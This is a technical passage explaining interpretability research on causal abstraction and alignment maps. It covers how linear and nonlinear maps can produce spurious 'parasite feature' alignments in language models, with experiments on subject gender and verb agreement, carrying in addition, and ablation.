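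They also followed the largest model through training. It began to learn the task around step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map had almost perfect IIA at every step, including before training. Rotations came close to perfect IIA only for the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. This makes the results with rotations look more trustworthy, an intuition the researchers share but say they cannot justify formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even rotations may learn part of the task.

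The comparison with untrained models shows that a high IIA does not establish that the network implements the algorithm, at least for nonlinear maps like these. A high score may still depend on what the network learned, but as with probes, a researcher has to show that it does.

### Which alignments should count

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Finding one that can be learned from limited data and works on new inputs is harder. A map trained on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with other names. The algorithm is about word order and should work for any name, so new names are a good test of whether the map is equally general. Held-out pairs with familiar names would not have revealed the problem.

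Geiger and colleagues defend causal abstraction as an account of what it takes to implement a computation, and argue that the question of which maps to allow is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. One of their examples, a second circuit for hierarchical equality, shows why some limit on the maps is necessary. The circuit computes the final answer, $D_2$, directly from all four items. It separately computes $D_1$, which records whether the first pair is equal, but its output copies $D_2$ and ignores $D_1$.

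We can relabel the circuit's states by keeping $D_1$ and replacing $D_2$ with a label that records whether $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree. The new label is "yes" exactly when the second pair is equal. With these labels, the circuit implements the two-step algorithm perfectly, including under interventions. If we change $D_1$ while keeping the new label fixed, $D_2$ must also change, and $D_2$ controls the output.

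A linear map could not achieve this. The same change in $D_1$ would have to raise $D_2$ for some inputs and lower it for others, but a linear map always turns the same difference into the same shift. Restricting $\phi$ to linear maps therefore rules out this trick, but not a simpler one in which the shift is always in the same direction.

Random labels are another safeguard. Sutter and colleagues mention that *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) had already applied Hewitt and Liang's random-label approach to interventions. If an alignment map can make a swap produce arbitrary changes in the output as easily as the predicted one, its success on the predicted change is weak evidence. An experiment on addition, described below, makes this kind of comparison.

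### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also create false alignments. Suppose one direction in a network's activations separates the inputs by some feature, and an unrelated direction affects the output. An alignment map can combine the two directions, so that swapping the feature appears to control the output. The paper calls this a *parasite feature*.

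Their example starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, continuing "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". They add a neuron that holds −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the model's outputs don't change. They then test an absurd algorithm in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones.

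To see how the absurd algorithm can pass, let $g$ be the value of the new neuron and $n$ the model's position along the direction that controls the verb. Suppose that the model outputs "is" when $n$ is negative and "are" when it is positive. "The man next to the counter" has $(g,n) = (-1,-1)$, and "The woman next to the counter" has $(1,-1)$. Both subjects are singular, so $n$ is the same for both. Take the linear alignment map

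$$\phi(g,n) = (g,\; n-g), \qquad \phi^{-1}(a,b) = (a,\; a+b),$$

and let the first new coordinate stand for gender. With "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, the swap goes as follows:

1. The map sends the base to $(-1, 0)$ and the source to $(1,-2)$.
2. Copying the first coordinate from the source gives $(1, 0)$.
3. The inverse map turns this into $(g,n) = (1, 1)$.
4. Since $n$ is now positive, the model outputs "are", as the absurd algorithm predicts.

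In the opposite direction, the swap gives $(-1,-3)$ and the model outputs "is", again as predicted. Swaps between two subjects of the same gender change nothing. The IIA is therefore 100%, although the model never uses the gender neuron. This happens because the swap changes $g$ while holding the second coordinate, $n-g$, fixed, which forces $n$ to change as well. Swapping the gender neuron alone would have had no effect.

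### Rotations and general linear maps

A rotation can combine the same two directions, but it cannot amplify the difference between inputs. If it reads along the diagonal between $g$ and $n$, it must also write along that diagonal. The swap from "man" to "woman" then moves the state from $(-1,-1)$ to $(0,0)$, which is on the boundary between "is" and "are". If the gender neuron's values were −3 and +3, the same swap would end at $n = 2$ and the model would output "are". So a rotation can also find a parasite feature if the inputs are far enough apart along the separating direction.

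A general linear map can make up for a small separation. If the neuron held only −0.1 and +0.1, the map $\phi(g,n) = (g,\, n-20g)$ would still move $n$ from −1 to 3. Variation within each class limits this, because the map also amplifies differences between two masculine subjects, and swapping one for the other should not change the verb.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose that the two classes are at least $2r$ apart along the separating direction, and that members of one class differ by at most $w$. Along the steering direction, the output is settled once the state is further than $t$ from the centre. Unaltered states reach at most $m$ from the centre and come no closer to either threshold than $c$. If the two directions are not parallel, a linear map that passes the test exists whenever

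$$\frac{m+t}{2r} < \frac{c}{w}.$$

The left side is the amplification needed to carry a state from one class past the far threshold. The right side is the most amplification that still leaves swaps within a class harmless. The condition does not require any connection between the feature and the output, and the theorem holds even when the two directions are perpendicular. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions, including $r > m + t$.

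This theorem is much less general than the one for unrestricted maps. It requires a feature that cleanly separates the inputs and a direction that controls the output, so it does not show that every algorithm fits every network. But language models contain many features and many directions that steer their output, and an algorithm with a single yes-or-no variable needs only one of each.

### Gender and verbs in real models

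Because real models have no added neurons, Sutter, Yao and colleagues searched for the gender-to-verb link in models without them. Their map was only slightly more complex than a rotation. It rotates the whole vector, then applies a linear map to two of the new coordinates, and the swap replaces one of those two. They trained the map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 others.

In Pythia-1B, these maps gave subject gender strong control over the verb, while rotations had a weaker but still noticeable effect. For two other models, the researchers reported the effect on a logarithmic scale, where a score of 2.83 means the swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb number by about 17. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer scored 2.83 with the extended maps and 2.03 with rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, the scores were 2.46 and 2.53 respectively, so the added flexibility gave no advantage.

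The GPT-2 result may be more worrying, because DAS usually uses rotations. An effect this large for a link that does not exist in English suggests that rotations can find parasite features in practice as well as in theory, though the paper does not settle this. These scores do not measure how often the model's preferred verb changed, since a verb can become 17 times more likely relative to the other verb and still be the less likely of the two. For comparison, real subject-verb agreement scored 4.3 in Pythia-1B's best layer.

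Another experiment tests whether generalisation to new words would expose such links. Llama 3.1 8B read sentences of the form "The X was Y and Z" and judged their sentiment. The adjectives should determine the answer, but the alignment map made it depend on whether X was a kind of entertainment or a kind of food. On test sentences whose nouns and adjectives had not appeared in training, swapping the topic raised the probability of the intended sentiment relative to the other by a factor of about 37.

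This result weakens the case for relying on generalisation to rule out false links. In the earlier experiment, the nonlinear map failed to generalise to new names, but here the false link carried over to new words, presumably because the model groups foods together and entertainments together. However, swaps between two nouns of the same kind still had an effect, so the alignment was imperfect and a stricter test might have detected the false link.

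### Carrying the one

Nobody would believe that gender controls verb number, so that parasite feature is harmless. The second main experiment concerns a feature that researchers had seriously proposed, the carry in addition. To add 27 and 64, one can add the ones digits to get 11, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. An earlier benchmark for interpretability methods included the hypothesis that language models represent this carry as a variable. If they do, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

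Llama 3.1 8B gets 99.1% of two-digit additions right, but rotations failed to align it with the carry variable in the benchmark's original experiments. Sutter, Yao and colleagues aligned the two using the extended maps. At layer 20, at least 96.6% of swaps on held-out problems gave the predicted answer. A researcher who looked only at this score would probably conclude that they had found the carry.

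They then trained new maps to make the same swap change the answer by a number other than 10. With a target of 3, for example, removing the carry should turn 91 into 88. No sensible method of addition works this way, yet accuracy was again at least 96.6% for every number from 1 to 9. This is the strongest evidence that the original alignment was spurious, because the map could attach the carry to any of ten changes about equally well. The test serves as a control task, and it shows that the success on 10 has almost no selectivity.

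The model may still have a carry variable. It must distinguish problems that need a carry from those that don't, since the map could read the difference, and it may use this information in some nonlinear form. The experiment shows that this alignment is not evidence of how the model does so.

### Looking at where the inputs lie

As a further check, Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved states to points across the plane formed by the two coordinates to which the map applies its linear step, and recorded how the output changed. Problems with and without a carry formed separate clusters along one diagonal, but moving along the other diagonal changed the answer. Both clusters lay in a region where the output did not change.

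If these two coordinates controlled the carry, moving a problem without a carry to where the problems with a carry lie should add 10 to its answer. Likewise, in the gender neuron example, giving "man" both of the values that belong to "woman" leaves $n$ at −1, and the model still outputs "is". The output changes only when we replace one coordinate and hold the other fixed, which creates a combination that none of the tested inputs produces. For real number agreement, by contrast, the singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

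Researchers disagree about whether unusual combinations are a problem in themselves. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion in which the separating direction has no effect on the output and the steering direction is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention may legitimately involve directions that the later layers ignore. Sutter, Yao and colleagues accept that this can be harmless, but object that the two features have no causal relation. We know from English grammar that this is true of gender and verb number, but a carry should change the answer by 10, so the carry case depends on the other checks.

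### Removing a direction

The last test is *ablation*, which removes the directions in question and measures how much performance drops. Removing the two-dimensional plane for the carry lowered Llama's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes instead left accuracy at 99.12%, with a variation of 0.13 points over ten trials. The carry plane therefore matters very little for addition, though removing it reduced accuracy somewhat more than removing random planes did.

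Sutter, Yao and colleagues note that language models can compensate for missing components, so a small drop does not prove that a model ignores the directions in question. Redundancy causes the same problem even without compensation. Suppose a network stores a truth value twice, as +1 or −1 in each of two entries, and the next layer uses the sign of their sum. Removing the first entry changes the sum from ±2 to ±1, so the output stays the same even though the network was using that entry.

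Removing a single direction found by any probe tests whether the network depends on that direction, but the network could still use the same information from elsewhere in the vector. In the example, a new probe fitted after the first removal would find the second entry, and removing both would change the output. To test whether the information is necessary, a researcher therefore has to refit the probe after each removal and continue until no probe of the chosen kind succeeds. Each round also removes more of the other information in the vector, so the researcher has to compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. The result also depends on the kind of probe, since a linear probe may fail while later layers can still extract the information nonlinearly.
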